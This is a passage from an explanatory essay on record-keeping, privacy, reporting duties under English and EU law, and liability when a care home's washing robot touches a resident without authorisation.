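Video would settle many disputes, but recording intimate care is itself an intrusion. The draft standard suggests storing a still image from the camera every ten seconds. A two-minute wash of the groin would then produce 12 pictures of the resident undressed, or 4,380 a year if the robot washed her daily. The caregivers surveyed by Londoño and colleagues associated care robots with risks from data collection, storage and surveillance.

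| Record | What it shows | What it misses or exposes | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force and position log | When, how hard and roughly where the robot touched her | Misses her expression and undetected tracking errors; reveals when she needed washing | Six months |
| Body outline | The same data, drawn on a plain figure | Makes a wrong position look convincing | Redraw it when needed |
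| Text of the exchange | The request and her answer | Misses her tone; may contain transcription errors | Six months |
| Sound | Sighs, hesitation and cries | Exposes private conversation and other people's voices | Seven days, if she agrees |
| Video | Nearly everything, including her face | Exposes her body to anyone who obtains it | None for intimate contact; otherwise one day, if she agrees |

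The retention periods are suggestions, and staff would keep the relevant minutes of data for longer once a complaint or investigation began. The outline is the most useful format for a conversation with the resident, because it shows her the robot's estimate of where its hand was without making her look at a photograph of herself. It should show uncertainty as a blurred patch, because a sharp dot on the thigh would make the estimate look more precise than it was.

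Even the force log is sensitive. Haklidir notes that health data collected by a care robot may come under the EU's stricter data-protection rules. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes robots that copy their black-box data to a central server after each mission. A care home should not send records of intimate care to a manufacturer this way. It could store the records on its own premises, require two people to open any record, and give the resident a list of everyone who has opened theirs. An engineer investigating a fault usually needs only a few minutes of motor data, without the resident's name.

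There is a serious case for video when a resident can't describe what happened to her and someone may have misused the robot. A recorder could overwrite its video every 30 seconds unless the robot detected a problem, but it would still film every wash, and it would lose the video of any problem the robot failed to detect. A carer in the room protects the resident better because the carer can intervene. The home shouldn't let the robot wash residents without a carer present if it would need to film those washes to trust them.

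### Duties to report and keep records

In England, care providers must tell the CQC without delay about serious injuries, abuse and allegations of abuse. Under the Care Act, the local authority must make enquiries if it suspects that an adult with care needs is at risk of abuse or neglect and can't protect herself because of those needs. These duties apply whether a person or a machine touched her. If a resident says that the robot "interfered with" her, she has made an allegation, and the home should report it without waiting for an engineer to rule out a sensor fault, because someone may have been steering the arm.

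Most incidents will be less serious than that. Winfield and colleagues report that the English health service records over 2 million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death. A home that recorded only injuries would miss the kind of incident that makes up more than 97 per cent of that total.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

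A washing robot that counts as machinery would be subject to these duties through the Machinery Regulation instead. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, under the amendment, the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation. A memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website lists the articles that the new rules must reflect, including those on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The rules must apply from 2 August 2028, and will apply directly in Northern Ireland. They won't bind a care home in England, although a manufacturer that sells across Europe may build the same recorder into every robot.

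A manufacturer could satisfy a logging rule with data that is useless for reviewing touch. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record may satisfy the wording of Article 12 and still not support human oversight. For example, a complete history of the robot's joint angles would not show whether the resident had agreed to be touched.

### Who answers for an unauthorised touch

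The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software and AI as well as hardware, and the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As Haklidir points out, it works only after harm has occurred. It allows compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A woman who was angry about 0.8 seconds of contact with her groin, but wasn't injured or made ill by it, would have no claim under the directive. In England, where the directive doesn't apply, she might still sue the home for battery or complain to the home and the regulator.

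Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep usable logs.

Under the working scheme, the home is accountable to the resident every time its robot touches her. She didn't choose the machine or its settings, and she shouldn't have to work out which component failed before anyone apologises or pays her compensation. The home can then pursue whoever caused the problem.

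| Cause | Who answers, besides the home |
|---|---|
| The tracking software was faulty | The manufacturer |
| The home had made the refusal detector less sensitive | Nobody, unless the manufacturer advised it |
| The named carer approved a wash without seeing the resident that day | The carer, though less so if understaffing made this normal |
| A remote operator deliberately touched her without permission | The operator personally, and possibly the operator's employer |
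| Two robots each followed their rules but lost one of her limits in a handover | Unclear |

The last case is difficult because harm can occur even when no single part has malfunctioned. Haklidir argues that the directive's idea of a defect was not designed for harm that builds up over a chain of handovers. Until the law is clearer, the home should settle the question in its contracts before it lets robots pass tasks to one another.

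People may also blame the nearest human. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for errors they did not fully control. Denise, waiting outside the curtain with her name on the record, is in that position. She can't see the cloth or check the robot's estimate of where the resident's hip is, but she can fairly answer for whether she saw the resident that morning and whether she came when the robot called.
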